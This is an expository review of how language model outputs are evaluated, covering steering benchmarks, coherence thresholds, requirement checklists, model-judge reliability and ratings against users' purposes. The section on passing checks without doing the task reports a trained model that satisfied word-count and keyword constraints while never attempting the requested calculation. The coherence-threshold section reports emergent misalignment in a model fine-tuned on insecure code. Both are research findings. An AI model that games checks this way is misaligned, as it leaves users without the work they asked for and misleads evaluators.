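Separate scales reveal a loss of quality only if someone thought to measure it. *MAxBench* (2026) keeps AxBench's three scores and adds two that measure variety. Suppose a developer steers a model towards animals and it mentions a dog in every response. Each response could still score 2 on all three AxBench scales, because a rater who reads the responses one at a time wouldn't notice the repetition.

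To detect this, MAxBench lists every animal mentioned across the responses and calculates the normalised entropy of the list:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n

Here pᵢ is animal i's share of the mentions, and n is the number of possible animals. The result is 0 if every mention is of a dog and 1 if the mentions are spread evenly over all n animals. MAxBench makes the same calculation for categories of animal, since a model might name many animals that are all in the same category.

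Yang and colleagues used SteerScope, a set of 15 measures, to compare 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. One assesses how clearly the concept comes through. Eleven assess side effects, including damage to fluency, mathematics, general knowledge and resistance to harmful requests. The other three cover how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

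One of the methods, A-PSR, comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who designed it to imitate the effect of a prompt on a model's activations. It beats prompting on AxBench's combined score. The separate scores for the smaller Gemma model show what that costs, with each change measured on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in instruction relevance | Loss in fluency |
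|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

A-PSR expresses the concept more clearly, but its responses lose over four times as much relevance to what the user asked. Someone who values the concept far more than relevance might still choose it, but a combined score applies the same weighting to everyone. Across all eleven side effects, no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage overall.

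SteerScope's tests in other languages are an even clearer case of one number hiding the cause of a failure. The researchers set each method up in English and then tried it on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Two methods, FLAS and DiffMean, kept a similar share of their improvement in the combined score, at 43% and 46%:

| | FLAS: English | FLAS: other languages | DiffMean: English | DiffMean: other languages |
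|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept score | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Loss in instruction relevance | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Loss in fluency | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

FLAS lost more than half of its effect on the concept. DiffMean kept all of its much smaller effect, but its responses became less relevant and less fluent. A developer would need to fix different problems in each method, which the percentages alone don't show. DiffMean's pattern was more common. Of the 13 methods compared, 11 reduced instruction relevance more in the other languages than in English, and nine reduced fluency more.

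Because SteerScope measures eleven side effects, it summarizes them with an equally weighted average. The ranking of the methods changes from one side effect to another, and a reader who looks only at the average again loses that information.

### Effectiveness against fluency

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, June 2026) compares three steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning as ways to make models talk about 60 concepts, such as carrots, in response to 100 generic prompts like "Tell a story". A model judge scored the responses on AxBench's three scales.

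In base models, which have learned to continue text but not to carry out requests, successful steering came with large losses in fluency and instruction following. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." In models trained to follow instructions, the same methods barely raised the concept score. Fluency stayed close to the maximum of 2 only because the steering had done so little, so a fluency score alone would have made these attempts look successful.

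Prompting and fine-tuning did better than steering on both the concept and fluency. But when the task was to remove something, in this case toxic language, all three steering methods were more effective than prompting or fine-tuning.

The researchers checked the judge by scoring about 1,200 responses themselves, without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often they and the judge gave the same score, with weighted kappa for each scale:

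| Scale | Same score | One point apart | Two points apart | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 992 | 141 | 55 | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 1,004 | 169 | 15 | 0.62 |
| Instruction following | 817 | 326 | 45 | 0.46 |

Fluency has a lower kappa than the concept score, even though the judge and the researchers agreed on it more often. This is probably because most responses were fluent, which raises the agreement expected by chance. The low kappa for instruction following reflects real disagreement. In 176 cases, the researchers gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. For example, when the prompt was "Explain a belief", a model defined the word "belief" instead of choosing a belief and explaining it. The judge rated the definition as relevant, while the researchers thought it missed the point of the instruction.

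Macocco and colleagues note that, apart from this one pattern, agreement on instruction following is close to that on the other scales, which is somewhat reassuring about the judge's general competence. But an intent-match scale should catch responses that stay on topic but miss what the user wanted, so these 176 cases are a poor choice to exclude. The judge also gave 72% of all responses the top score for instruction following, which left little room to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

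The study also tested simpler substitutes for the judge, including perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Researchers often use perplexity to check that steering hasn't damaged fluency, but it had no correlation with the judge's fluency scores across the study's combinations of model and method. Perplexity scores are better for predictable text, so endless repetition gets a good score and an original turn of phrase gets a bad one.

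A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. The carrot sentence has six different words out of ten, a ratio of 0.6, and repeating the sentence once halves the ratio to 0.3. The measure works here because repetition was the main fluency problem in these experiments. It would help little with the payroll responses, where Y's clumsy sentences may contain as many different words as X's elegant ones.

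### Coherence thresholds

Some researchers set a minimum score for writing quality instead of averaging that score with the others. This is common in studies of emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow bad habit also behaves badly in other situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues first described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, it gave some hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

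Such training can also damage a model enough that it writes nonsense, which a judge might mistake for malice. The researchers therefore had a model judge score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and again for coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence, and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment. They used the coherence score only to decide whether an answer counted, so high coherence could not make up for a harmful answer.

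A coherence threshold can make results hard to compare if researchers don't report how many responses they discarded. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are incoherent and 12 of the other 60 are misaligned. The misalignment rate is 20% among coherent answers but 12% among all answers. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports coherence alongside misalignment partly for this reason. Its models gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% for earlier open models, so very few answers were discarded.

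Steering studies use thresholds in a similar way. Heyman and Vandeputte use one judge for the target trait and another for coherence, and compare methods on their highly coherent responses. In tests of personality and emotion, Xenos and colleagues increase each method's strength and report its greatest effect while fluency and adherence to the prompt both stay above 85%. If a method scored 60 for the emotion with both other scores in the nineties, and 85 with fluency at 70, they would report 60 because fluency was below the threshold at the higher score.

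The choice of pass mark is partly arbitrary, and moving it can favour one method over another. Xenos and colleagues therefore repeat their comparison at several pass marks, and their method still performs best. With any pass mark, a response that barely passes counts the same as a perfect one. That is reasonable when the aim is to exclude broken text, but less so when readers care about the difference between adequate and excellent prose.

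### One name for several qualities

The strongest objection to separate scales is that their names don't reliably describe what the raters judged. A table with columns for fluency and coherence looks more precise than a single score, but it is not if readers don't know what the raters meant by those words.

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), by Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, surveyed 165 papers that used people to evaluate computer-generated text. The papers sometimes used different names for the same quality, or the same name for different qualities. The survey reduced their 204 names to 71 qualities.

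Current work has the same problem, even when one benchmark borrows from another. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses AxBench's three scores but extends their scales to 0 to 4. Its fluency score covers linguistic quality, coherence and readability, whereas AxBench's fluency score leaves out coherence. A response made of good sentences in a muddled order could therefore get full marks for fluency on AxBench and lose marks on the later benchmark.

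*Play Favorites* has a scale called conciseness, but raters use it to judge how focused the output is on the input. A long response that stays on the subject would score well, although few people would call it concise. SteerScope puts two measures under instruction following, the judge's relevance score and the score from IFEval, a test in which a program checks explicit requirements such as a word limit. A response can easily do well on one and badly on the other.

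Howcroft and colleagues called for standard terms and fuller reporting. In a related 2020 paper, Belz, Mille and Howcroft proposed classifying each quality by what the rater has to judge. Their scheme records what the rater compares the text with, whether a text can be fully correct, and whether the quality concerns the text's form, its content or both. AxBench's fluency concerns only form, while a fluency score that includes coherence also concerns content, so the scheme classifies them differently even though they share a name.

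Belz, Mille and Thomson's 2025 taxonomy builds on this work. It takes its standard names and definitions from three surveys of published evaluations and arranges them in a hierarchy, from broad qualities down to specific ones. Researchers can place their own criterion in the hierarchy, whatever they call it. If two papers' fluency scores belong in different places, the nearest heading above both shows what the papers have in common and how far their results can be compared.

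A standard name helps only if researchers adopt it, and even then raters may not follow its definition. Researchers can get much of the same benefit, with almost no extra work, by printing the exact question and scale they gave to raters. The objection also applies more strongly to overall scores. Two papers that report "fluency" may disagree about whether it includes coherence, but two that report "overall quality" may have measured entirely different things.

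## The case for checking requirements one by one

Evaluators have far less room to disagree about whether a response covers three named rivals than about its overall quality. An evaluator can turn a request into a list of requirements, then have a person, a model judge or a program mark each one as met or unmet. Good prose raises the score only if the list includes a requirement for it.

The payroll request might become five items: whether the response is a competitor analysis, whether it addresses the firm's clients, and, as three separate items, whether it covers each rival. Y meets all five. X meets four, because it addresses the sales managers instead of the clients. Y therefore ranks first, whereas the average of intent match, fluency and coherence put X first. The list also shows which requirement X missed.

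Four out of five is still a generous score for a memo that clients aren't allowed to see. The score also depends on how the evaluator divided up the request. If one item covered all three rivals, X would meet only two of three items. Anyone who builds a checklist has to decide how finely to split the request and how much each item should count.

### Constraints that a program can check

The most reliable items need no judgement. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, which uses 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing at least a given number of words, using no commas or ending with an exact phrase. They avoided instructions like "write with a funny tone" because people disagree about what counts as funny.

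To build each of the 541 prompts, the researchers added one to three of these instructions to a simple task. They used a language model to help remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

Even simple checks can give the wrong result. If a prompt asks for an email ending "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the formatting symbols stop the text from matching. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also checks the response without its bold and italic markers, its first line or its last line, and accepts it if any version passes. This can let through a response that exceeds a word limit, since deleting a line makes it shorter.

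On the strict score, GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the instructions in 2023, but it followed every instruction in only 76.89% of prompts. Running the same program on the same responses will give the same figures, and elegant wording does not affect them.

By 2025, IFEval was so easy that it no longer separated strong models from weak ones. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) report in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. They suspected that developers had trained models on IFEval's 25 constraints, so they built IFBench with 58 new ones, such as writing two statements for every question. They added these constraints to 300 prompts from real users. At IFBench's launch in July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%, although those scores are a poor guide to how today's models perform.

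Pyatkin and colleagues also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the drop in scores from IFEval doesn't prove that models had overfitted. One of their training experiments is better evidence of overfitting. A model trained on the same types of constraint as the test but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, did consistently worse than a model trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers worked at least as well as training on the test's range alone, so variety in the training data reduces overfitting.

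### Requests split into yes/no questions

A program can count hotel reviews but can't assess whether a summary captures their main points. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) split 500 requests into 2,250 yes/no questions for a person or a model to answer. One expert wrote each request and its questions, and another checked them.

One request asks for ten hotel reviews followed by a summary. Its eight questions ask whether:

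- the response includes hotel reviews
- there are exactly ten, from ten different customers
- each review is one sentence long
- five are positive and five negative
- each begins with "CUSTOMER" and the customer's number
- a summary follows the reviews
- the summary has two sentences
- the summary captures the overall sentiment and key points.

Suppose a response fails two of eight requirements because it has six positive reviews and four negative ones, and its summary runs to three sentences. InFoBench scores by the ratio of requirements met, so the response gets 6/8, or 0.75. Under an all-or-nothing rule, which IFEval uses for its prompt-level score, it gets 0.

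Across a whole benchmark, the ratio is:

ratio = requirements met in all responses / requirements in all requests

If a second request has only two requirements and the response meets both, InFoBench's ratio for the pair is 8/10, or 0.80. Averaging the separate ratios of 0.75 and 1 would give 0.875. InFoBench's figure is lower because its formula gives more weight to requests with more requirements. The all-or-nothing score is 0.50, because one of the two responses is fully correct.

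The right scoring rule depends on how the response will be used. If other software has to parse it, one formatting mistake can make the whole response unusable, so all-or-nothing scoring is realistic. A hotel manager could correct the reviews in a minute, so a score of 0.75 seems fairer in that case.

None of the eight questions covers grammar. A response with ten reviews and a summary, all clumsily written, could score 1, so an evaluator who cares about the wording has to add a question about it or score fluency separately.

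Raters agree more on these questions than on overall scores. Qin and colleagues had three language experts assess five models' responses to 50 requests, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions. For each pair of responses, the researchers worked out which one each expert had scored higher, or whether the two tied. The experts' agreement on these comparisons, measured by kappa, was 0.284 with the scale and 0.532 with the questions. The experts had already read every response by the time they reached the questions, which may have raised their agreement but probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The scale also requires each expert to decide how many points to take off for an extra sentence in the summary, whereas with a yes/no question they only have to answer no.

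The questions also worked well with GPT-4 as the judge. Its answers matched the experts' majority verdict 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers. GPT-4 cost $19.40, the crowd workers $187.50, and the experts about $1,400.

### Weighted rubrics written by experts

Some requirements matter much more than others, so HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, gives each requirement its own number of points. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own list of criteria. *Dissecting HealthBench* reports 48,562 criteria in total, created by 262 physicians across 60 countries. GPT-4.1 judges whether a response meets each criterion, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025).

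Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, explain the scoring. A criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Negative criteria describe faults, so a response "meets" one by committing the fault. The score is:

score = points from all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

In one of their examples, a clinician asks for help with a haemophilia patient whose joint won't stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The response covers the treatment in some detail but never tells the clinician to call for emergency help:

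| Criterion | Points if met | Points received |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to restore blood pressure | +7 | +7 |
| Recommends replacing the clotting factor, with a specific dose | +8 | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to 0, while *OPD Before RL* (2026) notes that HealthBench scores can be negative. If the lowest score is 0, a dangerous response counts the same as a merely useless one when an evaluator averages many responses.

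Negative points let one serious fault outweigh several merits, as it can in an overall judgement. But the penalty is explicit, so anyone who thinks a 10-point penalty is too harsh can change it.

OpenAI's HealthBench grades writing as well as content. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, instruction following and communication quality. Communication quality covers clarity, structure, length, level of detail and whether the response is suitably technical for its reader. An evaluator can report each axis separately to show how much of a model's score came from presentation. However, the overall score adds all the points together, so good presentation can make up for some missing content.

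### Passing the checks without doing the task

A response can pass every check and still be useless. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this when they trained models by rewarding them for meeting constraints that a program could check. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. It also asked for at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections and several unrelated words, including "interview" at least five times. The trained model kept repeating the required words in bold and never attempted the calculation.

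The training had a measurable cost. The table shows scores for an 8-billion-parameter model on both constraint benchmarks and on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares its responses with another model's:

| Version of the model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for constraints and general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

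For the version in the last row, the researchers used a second model to score each response for general quality. A response that met constraints earned an extra point if its quality score was above a cut-off and lost half a point if it wasn't. This reversed most of the fall on AlpacaEval 2 but also most of the gain on IFBench, so some of that gain had evidently come from responses that met the constraints but neglected the task.

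An InFoBench-style list would catch the flower-shop response, since one item would be whether it gives the right price. Longer lists have a milder version of the problem, because they often include general items that a model can satisfy without engaging with the case. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. On average, the models met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on disclaimers and clear communication, but only 38.8% of those specific to the case.

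Zheng and colleagues therefore give no credit to a response that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria. Above that, the score rises steadily:

score = (criteria met − 9) / 21

A response that meets 9 criteria scores 0 instead of 0.30, and one that meets 20 scores 0.52 instead of 0.67. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored 32.9% under this rule. In about half of the cases, a response could still pass the threshold on general items alone, but only about 1% of the responses that passed did so without any content specific to the case.

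Length can also inflate a checklist score, because a response that mentions more things may meet more items. HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes.

Another solution is to check what a response should have left out. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE, which scores recall (how much of the required content a response covers) separately from precision (how far its content is accurate and relevant). In a simplified example, an answer makes ten points, eight of them accurate and relevant, and covers three of the four required points. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.75. Adding ten irrelevant points would leave recall unchanged but lower precision to 0.4.

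On legal questions, DeCE's scores correlated at 0.78 with experts' judgements, compared with 0.35 for a language model judge that gave one overall score. General-purpose models tended to do better on recall and specialised models on precision. DeCE takes its criteria from a reference answer, so it is much harder to use for requests that many different responses could satisfy.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

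A checklist based on the prompt measures only instruction following. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that InFoBench deals mainly with explicit intentions. Y, for example, meets all five payroll items but doesn't cover the cost of switching supplier. The problem is worse with vague prompts, because a response can get full marks for meeting constraints that the user never set.

Experts can partly fill the gap by adding items the user didn't think to ask for. The clinician with the haemophilia patient didn't ask whether to call for help, but a physician knew the answer should cover it. This works best when almost everyone in the same situation needs the same thing.

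Checking requirements one by one works less well when users want different things. In another HealthBench conversation, which *OPD Before RL* quotes, someone with a sore neck from leaning over a phone asks how to improve their posture. One criterion gives 9 points for advice on posture and relieving the strain. Another gives 6 points for suggesting less texting and more phone calls. A user who dislikes phone calls might be happy with a response that left out this suggestion, but it would score only 9/15, or 0.6, on these two criteria.

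Experts' own answers don't satisfy long lists of criteria. Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases and had other physicians mark the answers. On average, the answers met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 34%, which the researchers used to set their threshold of 10. The 11 models averaged between 39.6% and 52.1%, even though a stricter grader marked them. The models may have been more thorough, or the physicians may have left out points they considered obvious or unimportant. Either way, it would be rash to conclude that the models' answers were more useful.

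Good lists also take a lot of time and money to produce. Each ClinConsensus case took a physician 8 to 16 hours to write and 2 to 4 hours to review, and the whole set cost about 1.6 million yuan. *LIFT* (2026) adds that hand-written lists are hard to extend to new fields. Language models can do much of the drafting. In the DeCE study, experts revised only 11.95% of the model-written criteria. But a model that drafts a list from the prompt alone has no more information about the user's unstated purpose than the model that wrote the response.

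### Whether graders apply the items correctly

Yes/no questions can still require interpretation. One of InFoBench's easier requests is for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of its yes/no questions is whether the questionnaire is helpful. Qin and colleagues admit that people would struggle to agree on what "helpful" means.

Graders can also differ in strictness. Zheng and colleagues compared their main model judge, GPT-5.1, with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The physicians disagreed with each other most about responses that were broadly sensible but left something implicit, such as a follow-up plan. Rankings were more stable than scores. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.1 with a judge trained on physicians' decisions, four of the top five models stayed in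 the top five. Checklist percentages are therefore safer for comparing models under one grader than for measuring how good a model is.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a broader test in September 2026 and extended it in October. They took 5,003 pairs, each a text and one criterion, from seven public benchmarks with human verdicts and divided them into nine panels. Two panels used yes/no criteria, and the other seven mainly used multi-level scales.

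Three of the judges were inexpensive language models. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which write no explanation and only return a probability for each permitted answer. All five worked from the same criteria. The table shows how often they matched the human verdict on the two yes/no panels and on two of the others:

| Panel | Jev | Decider | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
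|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench replies (yes/no) | 77.1% | 75.4% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Chemistry answers (yes/no) | 81.0% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Chatbot replies (scale) | 48.6% | 63.1% | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% |
| Learners' essays (scale) | 13.4% | 47.1% | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% |

The yes/no panels look much better, partly because a judge who guesses is more likely to be right with two options than with five. Human raters also found the essays difficult and matched one another's scores only 51.4% of the time.

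On HealthBench, the judges got roughly one verdict in four wrong. The median conversation has 11 criteria, so at that rate a typical response would receive about three wrong marks. These mistakes weren't random, so they wouldn't largely cancel out over thousands of responses as random ones would. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the 84 errors on the scaled panels about which Jev was most confident with the three language models' verdicts on the same items. In 96.0% of cases, the language models gave the same wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For the Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

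Adding more judges therefore helped very little. Taking a vote among them did not reliably beat the best single judge, and passing Jev's or the Decider's least certain verdicts to a language model raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points. These results held whether the language models saw one criterion at a time or the whole rubric, and also with each company's more expensive model.

Some of these apparent errors may not be real. On panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes were on items where the raters disagreed with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters followed conventions missing from the text the judges saw, which would explain why most judges gave lower marks than people did, though they call this explanation exploratory. If it is right, evaluators would gain more from writing clearer criteria than from adding another judge.

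In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested whether checklists help model judges reach better overall verdicts. Eight judges chose the better response in 885 pairs and scored 250 InFoBench responses from 1 to 5. The researchers compared using no checklist, using one every time, and using one only when a judge's repeated verdicts on the same item were inconsistent. GPT-4o wrote the checklists in six different ways.

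In the pairwise task, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. Using checklists selectively made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist method in that task, but in none of them in the scoring task. No method of writing the checklists was consistently best.

Furuhashi and colleagues then removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones made a judge's scores agree less with people's. In the checklists that had reduced agreement, about 40% of items had this effect. The researchers read a sample of these harmful items and found over 85% of them usable. Most of the usable ones matched items that people had written for the same requests.

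The human scores may be part of the problem, since the experts who gave them often disagreed. Suppose a user asks for a recommendation letter of about 250 words, and a rater gives a score of 5 to a charming letter of 150 words. A checklist item about length will then lower the judge's agreement with the rater, even though the letter is too short.

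## The case for judging against the individual user's purpose

Response Y does not cover the cost of switching supplier. To catch this, an evaluator has to find out what the payroll employee was trying to do and judge the response against that purpose.

The same response can suit one user's purpose but not another's. Suppose a second employee sends the same prompt on behalf of clients who have just signed three-year contracts and only want to monitor the market. These clients don't need information about switching costs, so Y might deserve a 5 for intent match from this employee and a 3 from the first. A rater who sees only the prompt and response can't tell which score is right, because both texts are identical in the two cases.

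*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether coffee is good for you. An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test language models. About 76% allowed many different detailed answers, 19% depended on personal opinion and 18% lacked essential information (a prompt could be in more than one group). Three models agreed that 1,881 prompts, or 53%, needed more context.

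A rater who doesn't know the user's purpose has to guess it, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, and different raters guess differently. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of outsiders read two conversations and chose the system the user would find more satisfying, or said the two were about the same. They agreed only 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189. Raters who have to guess the purpose can still see how well a response is written, so they are likely to judge it on that instead.

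### Ratings from the person who asked

The most direct solution is to have the person who made the request rate the response, as Arena does. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced HALIE, a framework for evaluating models while people use them. It records the whole session, including the final text, and the opinions of both the user and an outsider. The researchers collected 1,015 sessions with AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 and three versions of GPT-3 on five tasks: conversation, question answering, crosswords, summarising and writing metaphors.

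In the summarising task, 39 crowd workers corrected model-written summaries of news articles and then rated how helpful the model had been. Another 18 workers, who hadn't used the models, rated a sample of the original summaries. The two groups favoured different versions of GPT-3:

| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage |
|---|---|---|
| Users: helpfulness (1–5) | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| Users: word edits per summary | 12.4 | 16.3 |
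| Outsiders: consistent with the article | 65% | 89% |
| Outsiders: relevance (1–5) | 4.07 | 4.15 |
| Outsiders: coherence (1–5) | 4.70 | 4.51 |

TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the articles. Copied text rarely misreports its source, which probably explains the high consistency score, but users had to edit more of it. The two groups also answered different questions, so the contrast isn't purely between users and outsiders.

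The metaphor task produced a similar split. Users were most satisfied with the sentences they had written with TextDavinci, while outside raters preferred those written with Davinci, an older version. The task had only 32 users and seven outside raters, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Even an objective test of a model on its own can be a poor guide to how useful the model is. On nutrition questions, TextBabbage was the least accurate of the four models when it answered by itself, but people who used it as an assistant did as well as those who used the best model.

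Lee and colleagues gave their crowd workers set tasks, so the workers had no purposes of their own. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. They built MyScholarQA, which searches scientific papers and writes a report for a particular researcher. It infers the researcher's interests from papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor the report (such as adding a section on metrics), and carries out the suggestions they accept.

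In a standard test with simulated researchers, model judges preferred the tool's tailored suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But when five computer science students tried an early version on their own questions, they liked the two kinds about equally.

In the main study, 21 computer science researchers brought their own papers and questions to 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73% of the tool's output. Their complaints revealed nine common faults that the automatic measures had missed, including suggestions that were too narrow or strayed from what the researcher wanted to know.

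Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four model judges could predict these reactions, given the same material the researchers had seen and six worked examples. They matched each disliked item with two that the same person had liked, so a judge that always guessed "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that. The test was deliberately hard because one of the liked items was always the closest in style to the disliked one. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt or a specially trained judge might do better.

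*Information Satisfaction* (2026) reports a similar failure with summaries. Automatic scores agreed with readers' judgements of whether a summary met their information needs at or near chance level, even when the judge model had a profile of the reader. The judge models were fairly small or old, so the result may not hold for current ones.

But first-person ratings are expensive and hard to repeat. A developer with a new version of a model can't easily bring back the same 21 researchers, who have already read one report on their questions and may not need another.

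### Raters given added context

If the original user isn't available, an evaluator can give raters more information about what a user might want. Malaviya and colleagues had language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each prompt, with several possible answers to each question. For a request for a five-day trip around Switzerland, the questions cover the traveller's budget, interests and companions. The raters' context consisted of the questions with one answer to each. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

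The researchers compared three pairs of models under three conditions. Neither the raters nor the models saw the context in the first, only the raters saw it in the second, and both saw it in the third. Three people compared the responses to each of 100 prompts for every pair and condition, which made 2,700 ratings in all. Five model judges also compared the responses.

Agreement was the average share of raters who gave the most common verdict. Among human raters, it rose from 66–71% without context to 74–76% when both the raters and the models had context. This increase was significant for only one of the three pairs, while agreement among the model judges rose significantly for all three. Three people choosing at random between the first response, the second and a tie would average about 63% on this measure, so the human raters still disagreed often even with context.

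Context also changed which model won. These are the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ties making up the rest:

| Who saw the context | People: GPT-4o | People: Gemini | Model judges: GPT-4o | Model judges: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 53% |
| Raters only | 41% | 51% | 54% | 46% |
| Raters and models | 53% | 33% | 68% | 32% |

Giving only the human raters the context made almost no difference for this pair and didn't change the winner for either of the others. The raters switched to GPT-4o only when the models being compared had the context too, which suggests that GPT-4o made better use of it. When the judges were models, giving the context to the judges alone changed the winner in all three pairs.

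The raters also explained their choices. With context, they cited style, tone, length or clarity 5 to 7 percentage points less often, and relevance, correctness and completeness more often. This supports the claim that raters rely on surface qualities when they don't know the user's purpose. But the human raters with context had to start by checking both responses against every follow-up answer, which could have changed their reasons by itself.

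With invented context, an evaluator can test the same response against many possible users. A model judge rated how well GPT-4o's responses, written without context, suited different groups. The responses seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users best. Human ratings agreed moderately with the judge's on age (a correlation of 0.65) and culture (0.53) but only weakly on income (0.28).

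Extra information can also mislead a judge. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted facts about 47 people from their real chatbot conversations. They then had three annotators and five language models decide which facts should affect the answer to a new prompt. Each annotator chose about 20% of the facts, while the models chose 40% to 60%.

The annotators then compared responses tailored to the relevant facts with generic ones. They rated 54.6% of the tailored responses as no better than the generic ones, while the model judges rated the tailored responses more favorably. Several model judges gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning...", but such mentions made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. A model judge given information about the payroll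 renewals might similarly reward a response for using the word "renewal" even if it doesn't cover the cost of switching. The annotators weren't the users, and Zhang and colleagues say that ideally the user should be the judge.

### A purpose hidden from the model

Another method is to write down what the user wants and show it to the judge, while the model being tested sees only the original prompt. In the payroll case, the judge would read that the clients have renewals coming up and could then take marks off Y for leaving out the cost of switching. Other judges could apply the same standard to any number of responses.

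*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this method while training a small model to choose between answering directly, asking a clarifying question and doing both. For writing tasks, the judge scored each response from 0 to 4 using the user's intent, the prompt and an ideal answer. Under the judge's instructions, a thoughtful clarifying question counted as helpful when the intent was unclear. Without that rule, the method would penalise a model for failing to guess what only the user could have told it.

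The rest of the scoring makes the final score a weaker measure of whether a response matched the user's intent. The judge also considered how closely a response resembled the ideal answer, although a very different answer might have served the same purpose. The final quality score was the higher of the judge's score and BLEU, a measure of shared wording, so a response that reused enough of the reference text could score well even if the judge thought it missed the intent.

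In a user study, three annotators gave the trained model an average of 3.80 out of 5 on 20 writing prompts, compared with 3.20 for the original model. They rated responses to other people's requests, so the study doesn't show whether the judge's scores matched what the original users wanted.

Later benchmarks describe the hidden purpose in more detail. The judge in *LifeSim* (2026) receives a profile of the user, the situation and the intent, and marks each item on an intent checklist as met or unmet. The checklist keeps the advantages of yes/no questions, but its items come from the user's purpose instead of the prompt.

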